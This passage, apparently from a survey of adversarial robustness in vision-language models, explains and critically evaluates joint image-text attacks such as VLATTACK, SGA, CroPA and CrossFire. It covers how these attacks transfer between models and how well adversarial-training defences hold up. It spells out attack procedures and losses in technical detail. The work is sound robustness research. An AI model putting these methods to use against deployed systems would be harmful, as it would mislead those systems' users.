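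Attacks can also conflict because different users determine the best change to each input. In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) attacked systems that recommend products using pictures and descriptions, with the goal of promoting one unpopular product to as many users as possible. They found that the users who most influenced the picture's gradient were largely different from those who most influenced the description's, so the two changes served different groups.

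They then added a term that rewards the attack when the two gradients point the same way. In one system for baby products, PGD raised the share of users who were shown the product from 0.667% to 4.111% without this term and to 4.143% with it. Aligning the gradients consistently strengthened the attacks, but usually by little. These attacks changed the embeddings of pictures and descriptions, so the result may differ for attacks that change pixels and words.

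### Searching over both inputs

Co-Attack chooses the text once and never revises it. VLATTACK, by Yin and colleagues, tries many texts and keeps adapting the image to them. The attacker has the public model from which someone trained the target, and can also query the target itself. The search runs as follows:

1. Run PGD on the image with the original text, lowering the similarity between original and altered features in every block of the public model. Stop if the target's answer changes.
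2. Run BERT-Attack on the text with the original image, changing one word. Stop if the answer changes, and otherwise keep the altered texts that are close enough to the original.
3. Sort these texts by their similarity to the original. Take the first one and test it with the altered image.
4. If the answer stays the same, continue PGD on the image with this text in place and test again. If that fails, carry the new image over to the next text.

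In one example, the question is what material a table is made of. VLATTACK first tries "What material is the table make of?", updates the image, and then tries "What materials is the table made of?" Only the image adapts to the text in this stage, because BERT-Attack has already produced the list of texts using the original image.

The table gives the share of correctly answered cases that each attack flipped. The pixel budget was 16/255. OFA, BLIP and UniTAB are fused models, like ViLT.

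| Model and task | Image only | Text only | Sum of the two | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, questions | 65.2% | 17.2% | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| BLIP, questions | 25.0% | 21.0% | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| UniTAB, questions | 48.4% | 14.2% | 62.6% | 62.2% |
| OFA, questions | 54.1% | 10.2% | 64.3% | 78.8% |
| OFA, entailment | 29.2% | 10.5% | 39.7% | 41.8% |

VLATTACK tries attacking each input alone before it combines the attacks, so its overall success rates cannot show whether one attack cancels the other. They can show that some image-text pairs need both changes. When OFA answers questions, the success rates of the two single attacks add up to 64.3%, so at least 14.5 points of VLATTACK's success seem to come from pairs that neither attack flipped alone. For ViLT and UniTAB, the sum exceeds VLATTACK's rate, so we cannot tell from the totals whether any pairs needed both changes.

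Some of this extra success may come from trying more combinations. To test this, Yin and colleagues ran a version that pairs the finished image with each altered text without updating the image again. On every task they tried, this version did better than the single attacks but worse than the full search. Adapting the image to the text therefore helps, although the improvement could come from a better angle, from updating the image change to match the text, or from both.

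Yin and colleagues also varied how many of the 40 image steps VLATTACK runs before it introduces the altered texts. On ViLT, the attack succeeded most often with five steps, and less often as that number rose. Starting earlier also lets the attack try more texts, so this result does not isolate the effect of coordination either. They chose 20 steps to keep more of the questions natural.

Coordinating the image and text attacks cannot make up for a poorly chosen image loss. In the same question-answering experiments with ViLT, Co-Attack flipped 35.1% of the answers, while VLATTACK's image attack alone flipped 65.2%.

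Optimizing the image and text at the same time is difficult because the best change to each depends on the other. *JECA^2* (2026), an attack on image forensics models, therefore alternates between updating the image by PGD with the prompt's embedding fixed and updating the embedding with the image fixed.

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, optimize both changes together in an attack named MMAS. It looks for one image pattern and one shift of the text embedding that work on many inputs, and it estimates gradients from queries. To make the changes reinforce each other, it adds this term to the loss:

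R = ‖∇ᵥL · ∇ₜL‖

∇ᵥL is the gradient for the image change and ∇ₜL is the gradient for the text change. Fang and colleagues intend R to align the two directions, but the printed formula would not do so. MMAS minimizes the loss, so adding R with a positive weight favors a small product, and the product is zero when the gradients are at right angles. The formula also ignores the product's sign, so it treats gradients that point the same way and opposite ways alike. It does not define the product when the image and text gradients have different numbers of entries. The code that Fang and colleagues ran may differ from the printed formula.

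Their ablation used LLaVA, a model that answers in text, and measured how similar its answers were to the attacker's target, "I am sorry". A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Version of the attack | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| No image attack | 0.681 |
| No text attack | 0.693 |
| Both, without joint optimization | 0.793 |
| Full MMAS | 0.872 |

Even without joint optimization, changing both inputs worked better than changing one, so the attacks did not cancel each other out on average. Joint optimization raised the score by a further 0.079. But the ablation removed joint optimization as a whole, so it does not show whether the alignment term contributed. Running MMAS with that term's weight set to zero and everything else unchanged would show whether it did.

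## Does an attack on one modality carry over to the other?

An attack cannot carry over literally. A PGD perturbation is a list of shifts to colour values, and a sentence has no colour values to shift. Nor does replacing "dog" with "canine" have a counterpart in a photograph. But researchers use "transfer" for several other effects:

- Changing an image can alter which texts a model matches to it, or how the model uses a text.
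- An attacker can use a text to compute a change to an image, or an image to choose a change to a text.
- An altered image can keep fooling a model when someone pairs it with a different text.
- An attack developed on one model can fool another.

### An image change that alters how texts match

In an aligned model such as CLIP, moving an image's embedding changes its similarity to every text at once. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Zheng, Jiang and Deng (2024) altered only the images in Flickr30K and lowered CLIP's recall at rank 1 from 81.5% to zero when it searched for a caption, and from 62.1% to 0.1% when it searched for an image. BERT-Attack with one changed word left recall at 61.8% and 41.2% in the same two searches.

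In a fused model, an image attack can also change which part of the picture the model connects with a word. Zheng and colleagues altered a small patch in several pictures and mapped the areas that most influenced ALBEF for a given text. These areas matched the text before the attack but centred on the patch afterwards, although the text was the same.

### Using a text to compute an image change

The image attack that Zheng and colleagues used is the Feature Guidance Attack (FGA). It pushes the image's embedding e away from the embedding t₁ of a matching text and towards those of wrong texts, t₂ to tₘ. PGD does this by raising the loss

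L = −ln[exp(e·t₁) / (exp(e·t₁) + … + exp(e·tₘ))]

If several texts match the image, FGA averages this loss over them.

Suppose there are three texts, and e·t₁ = 3, e·t₂ = 2 and e·t₃ = 0. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. The slope of the loss with respect to e is then

−0.295t₁ + 0.26t₂ + 0.035t₃

so the attack moves the image away from the right text and mostly towards the closest wrong one. Zheng and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, where CLIP usually gave an attacked image the class that it had ranked second before the attack.

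On ImageNet's thousand classes, FGA lowered CLIP's accuracy from 62.3% to 0.004%. An attack that only pushed the image embedding away from its starting point lowered it to 15.3%, and even a single step of FGA lowered it further, to 5.5%. But when CLIP is used as a classifier, the texts are the class prompts, so FGA is essentially PGD with the ordinary label loss. The result therefore agrees with Su and Balogh's comparison of the two losses and does not show a new kind of transfer.

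The retrieval results are more informative because Zheng and colleagues varied the texts that guided the attack. The table gives CLIP's recall at rank 1 on Flickr30K.

| Texts that guide the image change | Caption search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.5% | 62.1% |
| None (embedding pushed away from its start) | 25.6% | 19.8% |
| Names of 80 kinds of object | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| Names of 1,000 ImageNet classes | 11.5% | 7.6% |
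| All the test captions | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An attacker who uses the test captions optimizes almost exactly what the test measures. The object names are better evidence that text helps the attack, because they come from outside the test. The attack pushed each image away from the five names that CLIP scored as most similar to it.

Using an image to choose a word helps less. Lu and colleagues replaced one word in each caption, choosing the replacement that most lowered the caption's similarity to the image. This fooled ALBEF in 13.0% of caption searches and 26.2% of image searches, without any changes to the images. BERT-Attack, aimed at the summary token of the joint embedding, did slightly better, with 15.4% and 30.5%. On the two versions of CLIP, using the image raised the success rate by 0.4 to 6.0 percentage points over BERT-Attack. A short caption has few usable replacements, which limits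 the gain from choosing among them better.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

Images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so it is hard to make an image stand in for a particular text. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to make ordinary photographs stand in for the text "A huge tiger". They used ImageBind, the encoder Sawai and Zhou later attacked.

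An earlier attack moves the photograph's embedding directly towards the text's. Dou and colleagues' attack, CrossFire, first uses an image generator to turn the text into a picture of a tiger. It then uses PGD to move the photograph's embedding towards the picture's. To test both attacks, the researchers fed the altered photographs' embeddings to another image generator. An attack succeeded if a classifier, choosing from a list of ten animals, labelled the generated image "tiger".

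The table shows results for 100 photographs from ImageNet. The cosine similarities are presumably to each attack's own target.

| Pixel budget | Text as target: success | Text as target: similarity | Picture as target: success | Picture as target: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.42 |
| 1/255 | 19% | 0.55 | 23% | 0.64 |
| 4/255 | 48% | 0.72 | 76% | 0.77 |
| 8/255 | 49% | 0.86 | 93% | 0.92 |
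| 32/255 | 57% | 0.96 | 99% | 0.99 |

The gap is visible before any attack. The photographs, whatever they showed, had an average similarity of 0.42 to the generated picture of a tiger. A real photograph of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to that picture but only 0.29 to the text "A huge tiger". An unrelated photograph can therefore be closer to a picture of a tiger than a tiger photograph is to its own description.

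PGD easily crossed this gap. At the largest budget, it raised the similarity to the text to 0.96, far above the real tiger image's 0.29, but the attack still failed 43% of the time. This is probably because real photographs do not have embeddings so close to a text, so the image generator never learned what to produce from such embeddings. Sawai and Zhou's results are consistent with this explanation, since their attack worked better when it kept the embedding near the usual region for images.

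The gap matters much less when a model only ranks texts against an image. If every text embedding contained the same extra component c, the image's dot product with each text would change by the same amount, e·c, and the ranking would stay the same. This may be why FGA can use text embeddings directly, while CrossFire works better with a picture.

CrossFire is less effective when the target involves more than one object. For the target "A dog is playing ball", with a budget of 8/255, only 49% of the generated images showed both the dog and the ball. When a language model generated text from the same embeddings, 9% of the texts mentioned both.

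Dou and colleagues also tested CrossFire on a system with OpenCLIP, an encoder the attack had not used. It still succeeded 86% of the time at 8/255. This may be an easy test, however, because ImageBind took its image and text encoders from OpenCLIP.

### When someone changes the text

An attacker who publishes an altered image cannot control which texts other people pair with it. Retrieval datasets such as Flickr30K, which has five captions per image, contain a simple version of this problem. Co-Attack computes its image change against only one caption, so the image may still match the other four.

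Lu and colleagues attribute about half of the failures on other models to these extra captions. Their table measures something slightly different. They took the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF after an attack on that model, and counted how many matched a caption the attack had not targeted on another model. SGA, in the last row, is their own Set-level Guidance Attack.

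| Attack | Matched no caption on ALBEF | Of these, matched another caption on TCL | On CLIP, vision transformer | On CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 74.6% | 46.8% | 41.7% | 41.8% |
| Co-Attack | 80.6% | 50.5% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 28.9% | 34.7% | 38.6% |

The 50.5% for Co-Attack is therefore a percentage of its successes on ALBEF, not of its failures on TCL. It also doesn't prove that the extra captions caused the failures, because the image would still match all its captions if the attack had no effect on TCL.

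Another comparison is better evidence. When Co-Attack stopped an image from matching the targeted caption on ALBEF, the image also failed to match that caption on TCL in 40.5% of cases. Yet Co-Attack fooled TCL in only 15.2% of caption searches, because TCL could still find another correct caption. For SGA, the two figures are much closer, at 54.4% and 45.4%.

SGA attacks the whole set of captions in three stages:

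1. Replace one word in each caption to make it less similar to the original image.
2. Make copies of the image at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original, and add a little noise. Run PGD to lower the total similarity between these copies and all the altered captions.
3. Choose a replacement word for the caption again, this time to make it less similar to the altered image.

The order of these stages hardly matters. Changing the image, then the text, then the image again fooled TCL in 45.8% of caption searches, compared with 45.4% for the usual order.

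For models that write answers, the text that varies is the prompt. Luo, Gu and colleagues (*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, 2024) used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to try to make a version of Flamingo answer "unknown" to any prompt about an altered image. They counted only exact matches as successes.

| How they made the image | Questions about that image | General questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
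|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one prompt | 39% | 24% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| With ten prompts | 86% | 67% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| With ten prompts and CroPA | 98% | 92% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

Using ten prompts accounts for most of the improvement, though adding still more prompts helped little. CroPA, short for Cross-Prompt Attack, also shifts the embeddings of the prompts while it alters the image. The two changes work against each other:

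min over δ_image of [ max over δ_prompt of loss for "unknown" ]

The image change makes "unknown" more likely and the prompt change makes it less likely, so the image has to work even with prompts changed to counteract it. Luo and colleagues use the prompt changes only while making the image, then test the image with ordinary prompts. When they converted the shifted word embeddings back into text, every one was still closest to its original word, so adding more written prompts would not cover the same variations.

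An adversarial image that works with many prompts may still fail on another model. CroPA's success rate was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two related models, and close to zero between models with very different architectures. It was also close to zero when Luo and colleagues added the same perturbation to other images.

### From ALBEF to other models

Lu and colleagues compared several attacks by crafting them on ALBEF and testing them on TCL and CLIP. They used Flickr30K, a pixel budget of 2/255 and at most one changed word per caption. Each cell gives the attack success rate at rank 1 for caption search, then for image search.

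| Attack made on ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, vision transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, PGD | 3.1% / 6.8% | 9.0% / 13.2% | 10.3% / 14.7% |
| Text only, BERT-Attack | 12.6% / 28.1% | 29.3% / 43.2% | 32.7% / 46.1% |
| Both, separate attack | 17.6% / 33.0% | 31.2% / 45.2% | 32.8% / 45.5% |
| Both, Co-Attack | 15.2% / 29.5% | 23.6% / 36.5% | 25.1% / 38.9% |
| Both, SGA | 45.4% / 55.3% | 33.4% / 44.2% | 34.9% / 46.6% |

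On ALBEF itself, Co-Attack is stronger than the separate attack, but it is weaker on the other three models. Coordinating the changes with a single caption seems to fit them too closely to ALBEF.

SGA more than doubles the separate attack's success in caption search on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF. On CLIP, SGA's success is within about two points of the separate attack's and slightly lower in one case. Lu and colleagues emphasize SGA's advantage over Co-Attack, which makes the improvement on CLIP look larger than it does against the separate attack.

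On CLIP, changing only the caption works nearly as well as SGA, though some of the replacement words may have made the caption wrong for the picture.

Captioning gives a cleaner test of whether image changes transfer, because the model receives no altered caption. Lu and colleagues used ALBEF to create adversarial images, then had BLIP describe them. BLIP's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with descriptions written by people, fell from 133.3 to 125.5 with Co-Attack and to 116.0 with SGA. The image changes carry over to BLIP, but the effect is modest at this perturbation budget.

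### Cross-modal guidance or image augmentation?

SGA's improvement on TCL could come from using more captions (cross-modal guidance) or more image sizes (image augmentation). Lu and colleagues varied each while keeping the other at its usual setting. The figures are success rates for caption search on TCL.

| Number used | Captions varied | Image sizes varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 34.0% |
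| 3 | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 45.9% | 45.9% |

Using five image sizes instead of one adds 11.9 points, about twice the 5.9 points gained by using five captions instead of one. Almost all of the caption gain comes from the second caption. Even with one image size, SGA succeeds more than twice as often as Co-Attack, so other differences, such as the loss and the added noise, probably matter too.

Zheng and colleagues combined FGA with altered captions and SGA's image resizing. This raised success in caption search over their own run of SGA, from 45.8% to 46.9% on TCL and from 33.6% to 36.1% on CLIP with a vision transformer. They then added momentum, which makes each PGD step depend partly on earlier gradients. Success rose to 52.3% on TCL, but only to 36.9% on CLIP. Most of the gain on TCL therefore came from momentum, while most of the smaller gain on CLIP came with FGA's guidance. In the other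 direction, from TCL to ALBEF, FGA without momentum did worse than SGA (44.8% versus 49.6%).

### Newer attacks with a larger pixel budget

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares newer attacks at a pixel budget of 8/255. The table also includes results from *Transform to Transfer* at the same budget. The two papers' figures for SGA and DRA differ by less than half a point in these columns, so their results should be comparable. All figures are success rates for caption search on Flickr30K.

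| Attack | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP, vision transformer | ALBEF to CLIP, convolutional | CLIP, vision transformer, to ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, BERT-Attack | 12.2% | 29.6% | 32.4% | 9.8% |
| Co-Attack | 39.9% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 8.9% |
| SGA | 87.4% | 37.1% | 39.9% | 22.8% |
| DRA | 91.9% | 46.7% | 49.9% | 28.1% |
| SA-AET | 96.2% | 55.8% | 57.6% | 36.4% |
| GLEAM | 96.3% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 51.8% |
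| DeBias-Attack | 97.7% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 61.5% |
| *Transform to Transfer* | 99.9% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 81.0% |

The larger budget raises SGA's success rate on TCL from 45.4% to 87.4%, but adds only four or five points on CLIP. A stronger image change is therefore not enough to make SGA work well on a different type of model. The newer attacks do much better, mainly by changing how they optimize the image. DRA, for example, uses extra images from the path that PGD takes, while GLEAM transforms the image in various ways.

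DeBias-Attack, from Yu and colleagues, tries to remove the part of the gradient that is peculiar to the model on which the attacker develops the attack. It estimates this part with an image that has almost no content, the average of all pictures in the dataset plus fresh noise at each step. PGD on this image produces a reference perturbation, which the attack then adds to the real image to compute a reference gradient r. If the main gradient g points partly in the same direction as r, the attack removes 90% of the overlap:

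d = g − 0.9 × (g·r / ‖r‖²) × r

For example, if g = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0.3, 4). The attack adds d to the gradient at the current image before it takes the next step.

Without the correction, the attack crafted on ALBEF fooled CLIP with a vision transformer in 56.9% of caption searches, about the same as SA-AET. With the correction, the rate rose to 70.1%. The gain comes from image optimization, not from a new use of text, and it depends heavily on how much of the overlap is removed. Removing all of it instead of 90% lowered the rate to 63.9%. On TCL, the correction reduced success slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%. The attack's lead on TCL is doubtful, because Yu and colleagues' main table gives 97.7% for what appears to be the same attack.

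The attack in *Transform to Transfer* has by far the highest success rates between different types of model. It also pushes correct matches much further down the rankings. When transferred from ALBEF to CLIP with a vision transformer, it removed every correct caption from the top ten in 78.7% of cases, compared with 14.1% for SGA. However, these figures combine the effects of the image and text changes, and some of the altered captions are plainly wrong. One changes a woman's pink dress to "turquoise", and another changes a "snowmobile" to a "bike". Success rates for the altered images with their original captions would show how much of the improvement comes from the image changes.

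Yu and colleagues' captioning test does isolate the effect of the image attack. At a pixel budget of 8/255, SGA lowered the CIDEr score from 133.3 to 91.2, and DeBias-Attack lowered it to 56.3. Adversarial images made on ALBEF for retrieval can therefore considerably worsen performance on a different task when the pixel budget is large enough.

Their evidence for commercial models is much weaker. They asked several models to describe the altered images and report success rates of 67.5% for GPT-4o and 67.7% for Claude 3.5. An attack counted as successful if the description's CLIP similarity to the image fell below the average for unaltered images. By that definition, roughly half of the unaltered images would probably count as successful attacks too. The definition also fits poorly with the 10.5% they report for BLIP-2, because a rate so far below half would suggest that the attack improved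 most of the descriptions.

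## Does training against image attacks protect against text attacks?

The usual defence against FGSM and PGD is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs. Training a joint model only on attacked images makes it much more resistant to image attacks but leaves it about as vulnerable to text attacks as before. Likewise, training on attacked texts does little against image attacks.

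### What a frozen encoder leaves unchanged

To train CLIP against image attacks, defenders usually freeze the text encoder's parameters and adjust only the image encoder. An altered caption therefore gets the same embedding as before the training. The image embeddings do change, which can make text attacks either less or more effective.

Training against image attacks can make text attacks harder or easier, depending on how it changes the gap between the correct caption's score and a wrong one's. Suppose CLIP gives a picture a similarity of 0.30 with the correct caption and 0.26 with a wrong one. A word swap that lowers the 0.30 by 0.05 makes CLIP rank the wrong caption higher. If training widens the gap from 0.04 to 0.07, the same swap fails, but if training narrows it, even weaker swaps succeed. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so it could well narrow the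 gap.

In a fused model, the defender can also retrain the layers that combine the two inputs. The model may then rely less on the image, which would make text attacks more damaging.

### Retraining CLIP on hateful memes

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* reports results from retraining one or both of CLIP's encoders on attacked memes. The table gives F1 under attack before and after retraining. Without attack or retraining, F1 was 75.00.

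| Retrained encoder | Attacked input | FGSM, before | FGSM, after | PGD, before | PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 64.00 | 70.10 | 62.34 | 71.65 |
| Image | Both | 62.60 | 62.12 | 61.12 | 71.76 |
| Text | Text | 63.55 | 68.94 | 62.29 | 72.76 |
| Text | Both | 62.60 | 64.13 | 61.12 | 70.80 |
| Both | Both | 62.60 | 69.89 | 61.12 | 71.39 |

The FGSM results are as expected with a frozen encoder. Retraining the image encoder recovers 6.1 points against the image attack, but the gain disappears when the attacker also changes the text. Retraining the text encoder gains only 1.5 points against the joint attack.

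The PGD results suggest the opposite. After the image encoder is retrained, adding a text attack raises F1 by 0.11. The same kind of attack lowered the original model's F1 by 12.71 points, and retraining did not change the text encoder. One possible explanation is that the text changes were computed against the original model and reused. Those changes moved the text embedding away from the original image embedding, and may have little effect once retraining has moved the image embedding. The abstract does not say whether the attacks were recomputed.

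Retraining both encoders recovers 59% of the F1 lost under FGSM and 74% of the F1 lost under PGD, leaving F1 5.11 and 3.61 points below the original 75.00, respectively. Neither result is the "complete recovery" that the paper claims requires retraining both encoders. Under PGD, retraining only the image encoder works slightly better than retraining both against the same joint attack, so only the FGSM results support the weaker claim that both encoders need retraining.

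The most direct test of whether protection carries over would be to retrain one encoder and then attack only the other input. No test here does this. Every test of a model with one retrained encoder attacks that encoder's own input.

### CLIP models hardened against image attacks

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) names TeCoA as the first adversarial training method for CLIP. TeCoA runs PGD against the correct class prompt, then trains the image encoder to match the attacked image to that prompt. A later method, FARE, needs no labels. It trains a new image encoder E_new to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder E_old gives the unaltered one:

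min over E_new of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖E_new(x + δ) − E_old(x)‖² ]

Because the embeddings stay close to the originals, developers can put a FARE encoder into a model that generates text without retraining the rest.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) present a newer method, TRAG, in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. TRAG measures how the text encoder responds to small changes in its input, and penalizes shifts in the image embedding most in the directions where that response is strong. They also ran BERT-Attack on eight versions of CLIP hardened against image attacks. The table shows results for three of them on Flickr30K. Each score is the average of recall at ranks 1 and 10 for caption search, and the image attack is PGD at 2/255.

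| Training method | No attack | Image attack | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 81.1% | 60.2% | 41.9% |
| FARE | 87.8% | 68.7% | 53.2% |
| TRAG | 89.2% | 73.7% | 54.2% |

These models lose 15 to 21 points under the image attack and 35 to 39 under the text attack. In retrieval, the image is usually easier to attack than the text, but training against image attacks has reversed this for these models.

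Cui and colleagues did not run BERT-Attack on an undefended CLIP, so we cannot tell from their table whether image training made text attacks slightly easier or harder. The eight models rank the same under BERT-Attack as with no attack, except that two adjacent models swap places. This suggests that resistance to text attacks depends on how well a model matches unaltered pairs, as in the example with the 0.04 lead, and not on how well it withstands image attacks.

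Their results for joint attacks are harder to trust, because Co-Attack left TeCoA with 51.7% while BERT-Attack on the text alone left it with 41.9%. The two attacks probably had different settings.

### Training the text encoder

Rocamora et al. apply FARE's idea to text. Their method, LEAF, trains the text encoder to give a misspelled sentence nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gives the correct one. For each training sentence, it does the following:

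1. Try a space at each of 50 random positions, and keep the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.
3. Adjust the text encoder to bring the altered sentence's embedding back towards the original one.

This attack is weaker but much faster than Charmer, an existing attack that searches over character edits. It takes about 3 seconds to attack 128 sentences, while the thorough version of Charmer takes 118 seconds. After one round of training on either attack, a small CLIP model correctly classified about 60% of news items attacked with Charmer.

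Changing one character can turn "bear" into "beer" or "stop" into "shop", so LEAF rejects edits that create new English words. Training without this rule raised the text encoder's accuracy under attack from 63.2% to 66.3%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 72.6% to 65.5%. Training "bear" and "beer" to have similar embeddings presumably makes class names harder to tell apart, and Rocamora et al. found that the embeddings of class names moved closer together.

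They then combined ordinary and hardened encoders in all four ways. They attacked ImageNet pictures with two versions of Auto-PGD at 2/255 and news texts with Charmer, which could change one character. To classify a news text, CLIP compares it with one picture for each topic. These are the accuracies for a large version of CLIP:

| Hardened encoder | Pictures, no attack | Pictures, attacked | News, no attack | News, attacked |
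|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Training against image attacks does not protect against text attacks, and training against text attacks does not protect against image attacks. Hardening the image encoder leaves accuracy on attacked news text almost unchanged, and hardening the text encoder leaves accuracy on attacked images at zero. In two larger models, hardening only the image encoder did not raise accuracy on attacked news text, which went from 37.6% to 37.5% in one model and from 35.8% to 32.9% in the other.

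Training against image attacks and training against text attacks also barely interfere with each other, so a defender can train the two encoders separately and then combine them. In image search on MSCOCO, changing two characters in the query lowered recall at rank 1 from 49.1% to 30.7% for the original model, but only from 48.7% to 40.2% for the model with both encoders adversarially trained.

These results concern character edits. Rocamora et al. left out word substitutions because they often change the meaning, so LEAF's protection against TextFooler or BERT-Attack is unknown. They also did not test simultaneous attacks on images and text, which they acknowledge might still succeed against encoders trained separately.

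### Training on attacked images and attacked texts

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Bai and colleagues adversarially trained both of CLIP's encoders with a method called MMCoA, before Rocamora et al. described their own work as the first adversarial training of CLIP's text encoder. MMCoA matches each attacked image with its unaltered text and each attacked text with its unaltered image. Zhou, Bai and colleagues argue that matching an attacked image with an attacked text would give the model no useful guidance, and that matching each attacked input only with its own original would not keep images and texts aligned.

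They tested CLIP as an image classifier, using PGD at 1/255 on the images and BERT-Attack on the class prompts. They also trained on attacked images alone and on attacked prompts alone, a direct test that the meme experiment did not include. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
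| Ordinary, on unaltered pairs | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Attacked images only | 53.5% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Attacked texts only | 51.5% | 3.1% | 50.8% | 8.0% |
| Both (MMCoA) | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Training on attacked images does not protect against the text attack, and training on attacked texts gives almost no protection against the image attack. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, training on attacked images raised accuracy under the text attack from 37.2% to 48.0%, but ordinary training on unaltered pairs raised it to 62.3%. The gain came from training on the dataset, and the image attacks added nothing to it. The same holds in the other direction on CIFAR-10, where training on attacked texts raised accuracy under the image attack from 9.3% to 28.9%, while ordinary training raised it to 63.9%.

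MMCoA protects against the text attack less well than training on attacked texts alone, so defending against both kinds of attack involves some trade-off. It beats training on attacked images alone by 14 points against image attacks. Much of that gain may come from the training settings, because a separately tuned TeCoA, which also trains only on attacked images, reached 41.5%.

The text results need careful interpretation because a prompt such as "This is a photo of a dog" has only one important word, and BERT-Attack mostly replaces that word. If it changes "dog" to another animal's name, a model that still matches the prompt to pictures of dogs has learned a wrong association. This might explain why the protection did not carry over when Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets, where no method made CLIP clearly more robust to text attacks.

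Including attacked texts in training also helped less in retrieval. Under Co-Attack on MSCOCO, recall at rank 1 for caption search was 3.9% for the original CLIP, 10.9% for TeCoA and 13.2% for MMCoA. For image search, TeCoA and MMCoA both reached 7.4%.

### Putting more protection on the weaker input

MMCoA gives its two losses equal weight. VARMAT, a training method from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, concentrates on whichever input is more vulnerable, using the slope-based measure they developed for comparing inputs. To the loss on attacked features, it adds a penalty for steep gradients:

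training loss = J(attacked features) + β · (‖∇J₁‖ + ‖∇J₂‖ + …)

Suppose the gradient has length 0.03 for the image and 0.1 for the text. Halving the text gradient lowers the penalty by 0.05β, while halving the image gradient lowers it by only 0.015β, so the penalty favors reducing the text gradient.

The full measure of vulnerability also includes the length of the feature vector, but VARMAT leaves this out because a model could avoid the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero. In one set-up, a version that included it scored higher than VARMAT against attacks on the features (72.8% versus 65.6%) but far lower against attacks on the inputs (2.8% versus 53.7%).

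A strong PGD attack on the video, sound and text features of clips labelled by sentiment reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 0%. Fast adversarial training based on FGSM raised accuracy under attack to 55.8%, and adding VARMAT's penalty raised it to 68.5%. Training only against attacks on the video, the weakest input, still gave 51.9%. Protection may have carried over from video to the other inputs, or the joint attack may have done most of its damage through the video. These attacks change numerical features, so the results are only weak evidence about attacks that swap words.

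### Detecting the input that disagrees

All the methods so far try to keep an attacked input from misleading the model. Yang, Lin and colleagues instead try to identify the attacked input and leave it out. Because their ordinary three-input models failed when an attacker changed just one input, they added a network that compares the features of the three inputs and estimates four probabilities: one for an attack on each input, and one for no attack. The robust model then computes

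output = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + p₃F₃ + p₀F₀

where F₁ uses every input except the first, F₂ every input except the second, F₃ every input except the third, and F₀ all three. If the network is 90% sure that someone has altered the first input, that input affects the output only through the remaining 10%.

The researchers trained this network and the fusion layers on attacked inputs but left the encoders unchanged. For car detection, they trained only 3.3% of the parameters. The table compares the result with a model that never receives the attacked input, whose performance is roughly the best this approach can achieve. The car figures are average precision, and the others are accuracy.

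| Task | Attacked input | Robust fusion | Model without that input | Attacked input identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming verbs in kitchen videos | Video frames | 48.0% | 55.8% | 73.4% |
| Detecting cars | Colour image | 85.1% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Video frames | 69.9% | 73.4% | 91.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Text, one word per sentence | 66.1% | 69.8% | 86.4% |

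These results are more convincing because the attacks were adaptive. Identifying the attacked input works best when the inputs carry similar information, such as the camera image and two depth maps used to detect cars. In the kitchen videos, frames, motion and sound overlap less, and the network correctly classified only 66.8% of unaltered clips as "no attack".

A model with one image and one text cannot use this method in the same way. With three inputs, two that agree can override the third. With only two, if a picture appears to show a cat and its caption reads "dog", either could be the altered one. The mismatch may also be genuine. In visual entailment, "contradiction" can be the correct answer, and a hateful meme may depend on a caption that clashes with its picture.

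The model could use other evidence, such as odd noise in the picture or an odd word in the caption, but an attacker who knows about this check can try to avoid it. An attacker who changes both inputs can also make them agree on a wrong answer. Yang, Lin and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs at once to future work.

### Cleaning the inputs

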